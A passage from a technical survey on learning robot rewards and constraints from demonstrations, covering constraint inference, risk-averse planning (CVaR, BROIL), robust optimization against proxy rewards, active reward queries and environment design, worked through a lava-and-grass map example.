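P(ξ | C) = exp(β r(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

where Z(C) adds up exp(β r) over the permitted routes. Learning alternates between two tasks:

1. Train a policy to earn as much of the known reward as possible under the current constraints.
2. Compare its behaviour with the expert's, and adjust a neural network so that it forbids states that the policy visits and the expert avoids.

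A further term in the objective favours the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

Suppose the known reward on Alice's training map is −1 for every cell, so shorter routes score higher. The grass route scores −4 and the dirt route −6. With β = 1 and no constraints, Alice would take the dirt route with probability 0.119. If grass is forbidden, she would take it with probability 1. Ten trips over the dirt are therefore about 1.7 billion times as probable with the constraint as without it.

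The method correctly found that Alice avoids grass, but it turned her preference into a prohibition. The robot would now drive any distance over dirt to avoid one cell of grass. A single demonstration that crosses grass would rule out the constraint, because such a demonstration has zero probability under it. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by learning constraints that the expert satisfies on average, such as using no more than 3 units of energy per trip. An average limit suits Alice's occasional trips over grass, but it suits lava less well because it can permit a rare crossing that destroys the robot.

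### How well learned constraints transfer

Anwar and colleagues tested whether constraints learned from one robot would work for another. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of a region behind its starting area, then transferred it to a simple point-shaped robot with a different task and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both robots matched the expert's performance under this constraint. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots received less reward than robots trained without constraints.

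Later comparisons were less favourable to Anwar and colleagues' method. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, trained a simulated robot to carry a bar on a tray without tilting it by more than 15 degrees, then gave it other objects. The method's success rate dropped sharply. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the learned constraint including details of the original task.

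Their own method infers the expert's whole reward, finds the part that the task explains, and treats the remainder as the constraint. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of tray-carrying trials, and on a real robot arm it transferred from a bar to a T-shaped object. The T-shaped object posed the same danger as the bar. The expert had kept the bar upright, and the robot could measure the T-shaped object's tilt in the same way.

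In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) consider only trajectories with higher reward than the expert's, reasoning that these must break a rule somewhere. They mark a state in such a trajectory as forbidden if it is further than a chosen distance from everything the expert did. In a test where the expert kept to a speed limit, a robot using their learned constraint broke the limit in about 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' method.

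The distance threshold acts as a prior on the size of the forbidden region. The method forbids almost everything the expert did not do when the threshold is near zero, and very little when it is high. In a test with obstacles in three dimensions, one version of the method found 94.2% of the forbidden region, but only 47.6% of what it marked was forbidden. The constraint also worked when Peng and Billard changed the starting points and goals but kept the same obstacles.

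Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, constraint learning recovers the set of states from which the expert could no longer avoid failure, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. This set includes positions just in front of a tree at high speed, as well as failures such as hitting the tree. Because the set depends on how the expert's robot moves, reusing the learned constraint on a different robot can be more dangerous than reusing it for a different goal.

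A competent expert avoids both the hazardous states and the larger set of states from which she couldn't avoid reaching them. She would behave identically if told to avoid either set, so a learner can't distinguish them from her demonstrations. The larger set depends on how she moves. Suppose her vehicle stops within one cell and the robot needs three. A constraint learned from her would permit the robot to travel at full speed two cells from lava, where it could no longer stop in time. A robot more agile than her vehicle would instead avoid places where it was safe.

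### Hazards beyond the expert's reach

Constraint learning infers constraints from rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't. No route on the training map crosses lava, so forbidding lava doesn't change the probability of any trip. Scobee and Sastry's method, which Anwar and colleagues build on, starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable, so it would never add lava. Anwar and colleagues' neural network would give a lava cell some value, but only by extrapolating from the terrain it was trained on. Constraint learning works in the lion example because the expert knew about the lion and could have taken its bridge.

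An expert who is unaware of the hazard causes even more trouble in constraint inference than in IRL. If Alice drives through lava once, every set of constraints that forbids lava gives her demonstration a probability of zero, and no prior can overcome that. In maximum entropy IRL, a strong enough prior could still outweigh her crossing. Peng and Billard's method would also classify lava as safe, because it assumes that every state in a demonstration is safe.

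Constraints are still useful for expressing knowledge from other sources. If an engineer or a vision-language model forbids lava, the robot must avoid it however long the detour, whereas with a weight of −10 the robot crosses the lava once the detour exceeds 22 cells. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) keeps an explicit collection of constraints separate from the planner and selects those that apply to each task. It acknowledges that a fixed collection may not represent a new hazard, so a second model inspects the plans, corrects them and identifies constraints to add. However, the engineer has to decide in advance whether the robot should stop, ask for help or relax the constraint if every route to the target crosses forbidden terrain.

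## Planning when the hazard's reward is unknown

With possible lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, a worst-case planner takes the detour, which returns −8, because the shortcut could return −22, −2 or +18. If the three weights are equally likely, other planning rules send the robot over the lava, so the engineer also has to choose how the robot acts on its uncertainty. (The calculations on this map are illustrations and do not come from any of the papers.)

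### Why averaging hides the uncertainty

The most obvious rule is to choose the route with the highest expected reward. With a linear reward,

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

so a route's score depends on the average weights and on nothing else about the distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this planner ignores the reward uncertainty that IRD works to obtain. The three lava weights average 0, so the shortcut scores −2 and the detour −8. The robot takes the same route as a literal agent with a lava weight of 0.

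Averaging does respond to a hazard that is bad enough. If the lowest of the three weights were −100, the mean would be −30 and the shortcut would score −62. But a planner that averages treats a terrain that is certainly harmless the same as one that may be either terrible or wonderful, if their means are equal.

### Cautious ways to score a route

Cautious rules take account of how much a route's reward varies between candidates. Write w₁, …, w_N for weights sampled from the posterior. Four such rules score a route ξ as follows:

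- worst case over the whole route: the minimum of wᵢ · φ(ξ) over all samples;
- worst case per cell: the minimum of wᵢ · φ(s) for each cell s, added up along the route;
- mean minus k standard deviations of w · φ(ξ);
- conditional value at risk (CVaR): the average of w · φ(ξ) over the worst fraction 1 − α of cases.

| Rule | Shortcut | Detour | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −2 | −8 | Shortcut |
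| Worst case, whole route | −22 | −8 | Detour |
| Worst case, per cell | −22 | −8 | Detour |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | −18.3 | −8 | Detour |
| CVaR over the worst half | −15.3 | −8 | Detour |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two worst-case rules in an appendix. The rules agree here because lava is the only terrain of unknown value. Suppose instead that a route crosses one cell of gravel and one of mud, and the robot has two reward samples. One gives gravel a value of −10 and mud a value of 0, and the other swaps them. Taking the worst sample for the whole route gives −10. Taking the worst sample for each cell separately gives −20, although neither sample makes both terrains bad.

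The per-cell rule is easier to plan with because it gives every cell a fixed reward, which an ordinary MDP planner can use. The whole-route rule can't be broken down into rewards for individual cells, so it needs a different method, such as a linear program.

In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the per-cell rule substantially more robust. They suspect this is because they used a limited number of samples. The per-cell rule can combine a warning about gravel from one sample with a warning about mud from another, whereas the whole-route rule needs one sample that contains both. Suppose each of 20 samples has a 10% chance of rating gravel as dangerous and, independently, a 10% chance of rating mud as dangerous. There is about a 77% chance that both warnings appear somewhere in the 20 samples, but only about an 18% chance that at least one sample contains both.

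Both worst-case rules become more cautious as the number of samples grows. If the lava weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the lowest of 10 samples is about −15 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −32. An engineer who draws more samples to improve accuracy therefore also changes how far the robot will drive to avoid lava. By contrast, the average of the worst 5% of samples settles at about −21 as the number of samples grows.

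The standard-deviation rule avoids this dependence too. The shortcut's return has a standard deviation of about 16.3, so the robot takes the detour once k exceeds about 0.37. But the rule penalises good surprises as well as bad ones. If lava were equally likely to be worth 0 or +10, the shortcut would return −2 or +18 and beat the detour in both cases. Its mean return would be 8 and its standard deviation 10, so with k = 2 it would score −12 and the robot would still take the detour.

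CVaR can't make that mistake, because a route that is better in every case also has a better average over its worst cases. On the two-route map, a CVaR planner takes the detour once α exceeds about 0.23, which means averaging over less than the worst 77% of cases. When the robot has a finite set of samples, the cut-off may fall in the middle of one of them, so planners use a definition that handles this:

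CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α) }

Here X is the return, σ is a trial cut-off, and (σ − X)₊ is the amount by which X falls below σ, or zero if it doesn't. For the shortcut with α = 0.5, the best cut-off is −2. The only return below it is −22, which is 20 lower and has a probability of one third, so the CVaR is −2 − (20/3)/0.5, or about −15.3.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, prefer CVaR to the better-known value at risk, which is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability α. Value at risk does not depend on how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose lava has a 2% chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise harmless. The shortcut then has an expected return of −6 and a value at risk of −2 at α = 0.95, so both measures favour crossing the lava. The shortcut's CVaR at the same α is −82. Finding the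 policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

### Why caution needs a reference point

Subtracting the same feature counts from every route doesn't change the choice of a planner that maximises expected reward, but it can change the choice of a cautious planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with two actions that have features φ₁ and φ₂. Subtracting φ₂ from both leaves the second action with zero features, so its reward is 0 under every sampled weight vector w. The first action's reward becomes w · (φ₁ − φ₂), which is negative under any sample that favours the second. A worst-case planner therefore picks the second action unless the first is better under every sample. Subtracting φ₁ instead would give the first action the same advantage, so the planner's choice can depend on where each feature's zero point is set, which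 is usually arbitrary.

The same thing happens on the two-route map, where a worst-case planner can end up in the lava:

| Subtracted from both routes | Shortcut's worst score | Detour's worst score | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −22 | −8 | Detour |
| The detour's counts | −14 | 0 | Detour |
| The shortcut's counts | 0 | −26 | Shortcut |
| Alice's training counts (6 dirt) | −16 | −2 | Detour |
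| Log of the normalising constant | −14 | −26 | Shortcut |

When the planner measures each route's reward relative to the shortcut through the lava, the worst case for the detour is that lava is worth +10 and the robot misses that reward. The planner therefore sends the robot through the lava to avoid that loss.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. Setting the features of the initial state to zero encourages the robot to stay where it is when the rewards elsewhere are very uncertain. Subtracting the average feature counts from training encourages it to choose a route like those it would have taken in training. The third subtracts log Σ exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) for each sample wᵢ, where the sum runs over the available routes ξ. A route's score is then the logarithm of its probability under maximum entropy IRL, so it measures how well the route compares with the alternatives.

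Training counts worked best in their tests. They attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. The logarithmic option does badly on the two-route map because the prior allows lava to be as good as it is bad. With the top weight at +10, the robot would take the detour only if the bottom weight were below −16. If the engineer ruled out positive lava weights, a bottom weight of −10 would be enough to make the robot take the detour.

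### Balancing return and risk with BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik call their method BROIL, after the title of their paper. It chooses the policy π that maximises

λ × E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

where R is the uncertain reward function and ψ measures how well the policy does under it. At λ = 1, BROIL plans for the average, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. With ψ as the return and α = 0.95, the shortcut on the two-route map scores −2λ − 22(1 − λ), so the robot takes the detour as long as λ is below 0.7.

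To find the best policy efficiently, BROIL works with expected visits instead of actions. Let u(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers must be non-negative and satisfy

Σₐ (I − γPₐᵀ) uᵃ = p₀

where uᵃ lists the visits that involve action a, Pₐ contains the transition probabilities for that action, and p₀ is the starting distribution. The equation requires the visits to each state to equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals from other states. For any sampled reward, the policy's return is the sum of u(s, a) times the reward, which is linear in u. The CVaR definition above then turns the whole problem into a linear program over u and σ. Dividing u(s, a) by the total visits to s gives the probability of taking action a there. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds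 on a laptop.

The first test of BROIL was on a factory that must decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing costs little on average, but the tail of its cost distribution grows longer as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.99, the policy for λ = 1 never replaced anything. The policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaced parts in the second and third of four stages, and always did in the last. Intermediate values of λ gave slightly lower expected return but much better results in the tail.

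The second experiment is closer to Alice's problem. An expert demonstrates a route to an exit over white cells, avoiding red ones, but she covers only part of the grid. From the cells she never visited, the shortest way out crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from a Bayesian IRL posterior and compared two versions of ψ: the policy's return, and that return minus the expert's return under the same reward. They call the second version baseline regret, although it compares the policy with the expert rather than with the best possible policy.

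At λ = 0, the plain version still cut through one red cell, while the regret version avoided red completely. The plain version's worst cases included rewards under which white cells were heavily penalized and red ones were only slightly worse, so leaving quickly was the safest choice. The regret version compares the plan with the expert's behavior. If white cells are heavily penalized, the expert also did badly, so the comparison largely cancels that penalty. The remaining worst cases are those in which red is much worse than white. As λ rose, the regret version became more willing to take the shortcut.

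Unlike lava in Alice's training, the red cells were within the expert's reach, so the expert's choice gave the learner some evidence about them. On the two-route map, the regret version chooses the same route as the plain one, because Alice's training route has a return of −6 under all three lava weights.

### Caution without a model of the environment

BROIL's linear program needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace it with trial and error. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy in four repeated steps:

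1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward.
3. Find the CVaR cut-off σ from those scores.
4. Adjust the policy, giving more influence to the rewards under which it did worst.

Each reward's weight is its probability multiplied by λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the policy's score under that reward is in the tail (at or below σ), and by λ otherwise. With α = 0.9 and λ = 0.15, a reward in the tail has about 58 times the weight of an equally probable reward outside it.

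Javed and colleagues used these settings in a test that closely resembles Alice's case. A simulated robot arm had to reach a target after learning from five pairs of ranked demonstrations, none of which entered a certain region of the table. The posterior included weights from −1 to +1 for that region. In the test, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
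|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Mean reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Each figure is an average over 200-step runs. Both the most likely reward and the mean reward happened to give the region a positive weight, though the demonstrations gave no information about it. The arm could usually go around the region, so caution did not keep it from its target here. The results varied widely between runs and come from only three training seeds, so the difference of a few steps at the target means little.

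In a navigation task, Javed and colleagues gave a grey area an average bonus of +5 but a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. (Their printed formula subtracts the bonus, but the text and the averages make sense only if the robot receives it.) With high λ the robot drove straight through the area, and with low λ it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided the area. Setting λ to 0, the most cautious setting, made training unstable, and the resulting policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect that the abrupt jump in weight at σ is the cause, but a smoother measure of risk gave similar results.

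These planners also need a posterior, which can be slow to compute. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster method, QVIRL. It learns a distribution over Q-values, which are the expected discounted returns from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, and then derives the distribution over rewards from them. This takes much less computation than solving the MDP for every candidate reward.

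An example in the paper's supplement has one unknown tile on a small grid. The learner knows every other reward and gives this one a normal prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. It observes one demonstration, which doesn't settle whether the tile is worth entering. From the bottom-right cell, the robot can reach the goal by cutting through the tile or going round it. When the robot plans with the posterior mean, cutting through has a Q-value of 8.0 and going round has 5.2, so it enters the tile. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the Q-value of cutting through falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round.

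That drop of 5.3 is smaller than the prior alone would cause. Two prior standard deviations are 20, or 16 after one step of discounting at the example's rate of 0.8, so the learner seems to have learned something about the tile from the demonstration. Alice's demonstrations would leave the standard deviation for lava at its prior value, so the same rule would penalise the shortcut more heavily.

### The case for averaging

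Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, minimise the average loss over a bounded set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. They argue that picking one of these rewards is too optimistic, and that planning for the worst one can be too conservative and hard to compute. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the set's average reward, called its centroid.

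A uniform prior over rewards between −1 and +1 can make one expert policy more probable than another before any demonstrations arrive, so Lazzati and Metelli instead average over a set in which every policy has an equal share of the volume. If the expert always acts optimally, the centroid assigns 1 to her action in each state she visits and 0 to every other action there. For a noisy maximum entropy expert, it is the logarithm of the probability that she takes the action. Both formulas require only the demonstrations, and a robot that plans with the exact centroid in the original environment does as well as it would with the expert's own reward.

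The method does poorly on terrain that was absent from training. It requires the test MDP to have the same states and actions as the training MDP, so the engineer must list the lava cells in advance as states the expert never visited. For an optimal expert, the algorithm then gives every action in an unvisited state a reward of 1/A, where A is the number of actions. With five actions, that reward is 0.2, while an action the expert never took in a visited state gets 0. The robot could therefore earn more by crossing lava than by driving over known dirt in a direction the expert never took.

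When the expert is noisy, the algorithm treats lava much more cautiously, but only as a side effect of how it avoids taking the logarithm of zero. It replaces very small action probabilities with a minimum value. Every action in an unvisited state receives this minimum and, with it, the lowest reward the algorithm can assign. The theorem behind the formula does not justify this default, because it assumes that the expert reaches every state. An engineer who knows about the lava can use another part of the method to set explicit constraints on where the robot may go.

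### Robustness to rewards that resemble the proxy

Instead of sampling from a posterior, one can guard against every reward that sufficiently resembles the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy over the states and actions that this policy visits, then look for the policy with the best worst-case return over all such rewards. After rescaling the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, they arrive at the objective

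r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

Here E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its visits differ from those of the reference policy. A lower r means less trust in the proxy and a larger penalty for departing from the reference policy. The objective is a lower bound on how much the new policy improves the true reward, provided the new policy goes only where the reference policy also goes.

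The penalty rises steeply as the reference policy visits a terrain less often. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time on lava and the new one spends half, lava adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25 to χ². If the reference policy spends only 0.01% of its time there, lava adds 2,500. If it never touches lava, the correlation doesn't constrain lava's reward, which Liu and colleagues note can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A worst-case planner would then accept any detour over familiar ground to avoid lava. This protects the robot more than a prior that stops at −10, but the planner would avoid harmless gravel just as strictly if the reference policy had never touched it.

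Setting r from the training data would remove the protection. On Alice's lava-free map, her proxy and her true reward agree about every cell, so their correlation is exactly 1. The factor √(1 − r²) is then 0, and an engineer who used the formula without checking where the new policy goes would again be maximising the proxy. To avoid this, the engineer would need to choose a lower r or forbid unvisited terrain separately. The method also assumes that the reference policy operates in the same environment as the new one. If the reference policy had only been run on the training map, and the engineer treated every cell as a separate state, the dirt cells on the detour would count as unvisited, just like the lava.

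### What caution costs

On the two-route map, the detour earns 6 less reward than the route through the lava if lava is harmless, and 26 less if each lava cell is worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids potentially good things, "like a giant pot of gold", as well as lava.

Bajgar and colleagues measured this loss on 100 random grids, each with five short demonstrations. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100, then evaluated the learned policies over an accurate sample of rewards from the posterior. CVaR here is a policy's average score over the 10% of sampled rewards on which it scores lowest.

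| Source of the posterior | Planning rule | Expected return | CVaR | Return under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sampling | Mean | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| Accurate sampling | CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |

With accurate sampling, cautious planning lowered expected return by 4.4 and raised return in the worst cases by 2.2. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, it lowered expected return by 16.8 and raised return in the worst cases by 0.7. Both gains are within the margin of error. The rewards on these grids came from a normal distribution without a rare catastrophe like lava, so there was less for caution to protect against. Still, the comparison suggests that caution can greatly reduce expected return when the planner's posterior is inaccurate about the worst cases.

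Brown and colleagues reply that tolerance for risk should depend on the stakes. A car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but much less is at stake when a robot vacuum cleaner encounters a new floor pattern. BROIL therefore lets the user set λ. Brown and colleagues don't recommend ignoring the expected return even in dangerous settings, since a car that did so might never merge onto a busy motorway.

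Maximising the average reward is enough if the engineer can reliably estimate the probability of each possible reward, because the reward values already reflect the stakes. If lava is worth either −100 or 0, for example, the average favours the detour whenever the probability of −100 is above 3%. But Alice's demonstrations cannot supply that probability, and extra caution gives some protection against a bad guess.

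How cautious the robot should be depends on how often it encounters something new. Suppose it makes 100 trips, each past a different unknown terrain, and only one of these is as bad as lava. Always taking the detour loses 594 units of reward on the 99 harmless terrains and saves 194 on the dangerous one, so it isn't worthwhile for a vacuum cleaner. If the dangerous terrain carried a penalty of 1,000 per cell, as a collision might for a car, the detour would save 1,994, more than three times what it loses on the harmless terrains.

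## Asking the expert and choosing new demonstration environments

Instead of guessing how bad lava is, the robot can ask Alice. Suppose again that the lava weight is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. If she tells the robot which it is, the robot takes the detour at −10 and the shortcut at the other two weights. Its returns are then −8, −2 and +18, an average of 2.67. Without her answer, a planner that averages takes the shortcut and expects −2, while a worst-case planner takes the detour and gets −8. The answer is therefore worth 4.67 to the first planner and 10.67 to the second. (As before, the calculations on the two-route map are illustrations and come from none of the papers.)

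Most of the cautious planner's gain from the answer comes from the possibility that lava has a weight of +10, in which case taking the detour gives up 26. If the engineer rules out positive weights, leaving only −10 and 0, both planners take the detour and the answer is worth 3 to each.

The robot does not need to know the exact weight of lava to choose a route on this map. Asking the expert "Is a cell of lava worse than −3?" is just as useful, because the answer leads to the same choice. If the detour were longer, the useful threshold would be lower.

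How much effort a question is worth depends on how often its answer matters. In the earlier example, one of 100 unknown terrains is as bad as lava. Asking about every terrain saves 594 compared with always taking the detour, or 5.94 per question, and 194 compared with always taking the shortcut, or 1.94 per question. These figures assume that Alice answers according to her true reward.

### Choosing between proxy rewards

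*Active Inverse Reward Design* replaces the designer's single choice of a proxy with a series of smaller choices, called queries. In each query, the learner offers her a few proxy rewards, and she picks the one whose behaviour in the training environment she judges best. The learner then updates its distribution over true rewards by the IRD rule.

Small sets of proxies help because they make the expert compare behaviours she would otherwise reject. In the flight-booking example, Alice's favourite is the $7 nonstop flight, so if she could choose any proxy, she would only keep confirming that preference. The learner instead offers two proxies that ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 flight and the other to an $8 flight. Alice picks the second, which shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

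The learner selects the query with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The first term is large when the learner cannot predict Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew her true reward, because she sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the learner asks Alice to choose between proxies with lava weights of −10 and 0. On the training map, both send the robot over the dirt, so she is equally likely to pick either, whatever she thinks of lava, and the information gain is zero. No other query on that map could provide information about lava's weight either. On the test map, the −10 proxy leads to the detour and the 0 proxy to the shortcut. With β at 1, the information gain is about 0.91 of the 1.58 bits needed to tell the three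 possible weights apart. The paper acknowledges that its method cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, and suggests designing new environments to address this.

Alice can also answer a feature query, in which the learner fixes most of the weights and she sets the rest, perhaps by moving a slider and watching the route change. On the test map, the route changes only when the lava slider crosses −3, so her exact setting would add no further information.

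The experiments used simulated answers in two settings, a choice among 100 flights and a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small queries led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary IRD. Large queries did better at first because they quickly revealed the best behaviour in training. Selecting queries for information gain improved the results further. However, the learner always planned with the average reward, so these experiments do not show how well it would avoid a hazard before asking about it.

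### Repeating the questions in new environments

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended the method to environments that the robot encounters after deployment. The procedure combines queries with cautious planning:

1. Deploy the robot with its current distribution over rewards and a risk-averse planner.
2. Store the environments it encounters until they fill a batch.
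3. Choose the set of proxy rewards that promises the highest information gain over the whole batch.
4. Ask the person which proxy works best in each environment separately, and update the distribution after each answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then carry the distribution over to the next batch.

The robot may have to get past the lava before anyone answers a question about it, so its safety on the first encounter depends on the planner and the prior. But the planner can be too cautious to be useful. In some of Liampas's examples, the robot stayed near its starting point because every route to the goal looked too uncertain.

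In simulations on 12 × 12 grids, the original method came close to the best possible behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. With batches, Liampas needed 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of the batches. In these counts, a single query over ten environments counts as ten answers. Asking for one answer per batch did not work, because a proxy could be the best in one environment and the worst in another.

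In one experiment, each of six batches introduced features that had been zero in all earlier batches, much as lava first appears in the test environment. The robot reached near-optimal behaviour after about 40 answers, which is four batches at ten answers per batch. It could not have learned about the features introduced in the last two batches from those answers, because the environments they came from lacked those features.

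The set of candidate rewards may explain this result. *Active Inverse Reward Design* used a million randomly generated candidates that included the true reward. If Liampas used a similar set, the robot could have identified the true reward from its weights on familiar features alone, and so learned the weights on features it had never encountered. With a real designer, the true reward may not be among the candidates.

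The simulated person knew the correct weight of every new feature as soon as it appeared, so the experiment shows how quickly the robot can learn from someone who already understands the hazard.

### Building environments for the next demonstration

Demonstrations can also provide new information if the learner chooses where they take place. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select the environment T that solves

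max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π; R, T)]

The Bayesian regret of a policy π is the difference between V*, the best return possible under a reward R, and V, the return of π under R, averaged over the learner's distribution of rewards. The learner finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret in each environment, then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even that policy has high regret.

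On the training map, the dirt route is best under all three lava weights, so its regret is zero. On the test map, the shortcut has a regret of 14 if the lava weight is −10 and zero otherwise, which averages 4.67. The detour's regret averages 10.67. The test map's score is the lower average, 4.67, which is higher than the training map's zero, so the learner asks for a demonstration on the test map. Alice's answer improved the averaging planner's expected return by the same 4.67. The rule picks the environment where knowing the reward would most improve the robot's behaviour.

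For small problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues combine this rule with Bayesian IRL. The learner samples rewards from the posterior, finds the environment with the highest score, observes the expert there and updates the posterior. For larger problems, they run IRL separately on the demonstrations from each environment and use the resulting rewards in place of posterior samples. This substitution could fail for a hazard like lava. If no earlier environment contained lava, the separate estimates of its reward may differ only by chance, or not at all.

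The Bayesian version was demonstrated in a maze with lava. The expert heads for the nearest of three goals and avoids the lava, and the learner can move the obstacles but not the goals or the lava. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had found all three goals and the strips of lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Randomly generated mazes also failed to reveal everything, and some were impossible to solve. However, the lava was present from the beginning, and the expert knew how bad it was.

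The evidence from larger problems is mixed. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each learner 50 demonstrations and tested the recovered rewards in ten new environments per task. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Test task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
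| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments helped in all four tasks, although in the maze, randomly chosen ones barely improved on a single environment. Choosing environments by regret clearly beat random selection only in the maze and Swimmer.

### Selecting environments by information gain

Villin and colleagues also choose environments for demonstrations, but their aim is to learn every part of the reward that the available environments can reveal. Their algorithm uses the same measure of curvature as the earlier check for undetermined directions:

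1. Use a random policy to find the identifiable subspace of each available environment.
2. Warm up by collecting demonstrations in each environment in turn.
3. Fit one set of reward weights to all the demonstrations so far.
4. Use these weights to estimate the information gain of each environment.
5. Request a demonstration in the environment with the largest gain, refit the weights, and return to step 4.

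The information gain of an environment P after k rounds is

gₖ(P) = max over v of (curvature of P along v) / (curvature collected so far along v)

where v ranges over the directions that at least one available environment can reveal. The gain is large when P would provide plenty of information about something the demonstrations have barely covered.

Suppose the engineer has nine copies of Alice's training map and one test map with lava. With dirt fixed at −1, demonstrations on the copies give information only about the grass weight, and demonstrations on the test map give information only about the lava weight. After n demonstrations about one weight, the gain from one more is 1/n. The algorithm therefore divides its requests equally between grass and lava. Ignoring the warm-up, about 50 of 100 demonstrations take place on the test map, compared with 10 if the learner rotates through all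 ten maps.

The main theorem reflects this saving. After the warm-up, the algorithm's largest shortfall in any available environment is at most of the order

d⋆ × d_U / N

up to constants and logarithmic factors. N is the total number of demonstrations, so doubling it roughly halves the bound. The number d_U counts the independent directions that the environments reveal together, which is two in the example. The effective dimension d⋆ also grows with how much the expert's feature counts vary by chance. In the corresponding bound for rotation, the number of environments can take the place of d_U. The theorem requires the warm-up to use no more than half of the rounds, and it limits how many demonstrations the learner collects in each round.

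The warm-up is needed because the learner calculates the gains from its own estimate of the reward, which could be badly wrong at first. The condition for ending it is so conservative that, with the experiments' settings, the formula gives a warm-up of more than a million demonstrations, whereas each learner received 100 in total. The experiments therefore support the selection rule but do not test the theorem under its own conditions.

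In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 mazes of 49 cells each. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100, which is the fivefold reduction Villin and colleagues report. The version with a warm-up, which took up a third of the budget, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. In the test on unseen transitions described earlier, where the ten training environments differed unevenly, the largest shortfall was 0.20 under rotation, 0.17 under the regret-based method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.13 under active choice without a warm-up. When the environments differed evenly, the three methods were within 0.005 of each other.

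The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze like this, the expert wanders at random, which shows that she values the reachable cells equally. Kleine Buening and colleagues regard unsolvable mazes as a waste of demonstrations, and their regret rule tends not to choose them because no policy can do much better than another there. But unsolvable mazes can be useful for learning about hazards. If Alice wandered over dirt but avoided lava on a map with no reachable target, she would show that she disliked lava itself.

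If arranging environments one at a time is impractical, the engineer can choose the whole series in advance, calculating the gains with all reward weights set to zero. Choosing in advance worked nearly as well as active selection on some sets of random MDPs, but it did worse than rotation in the mazes.

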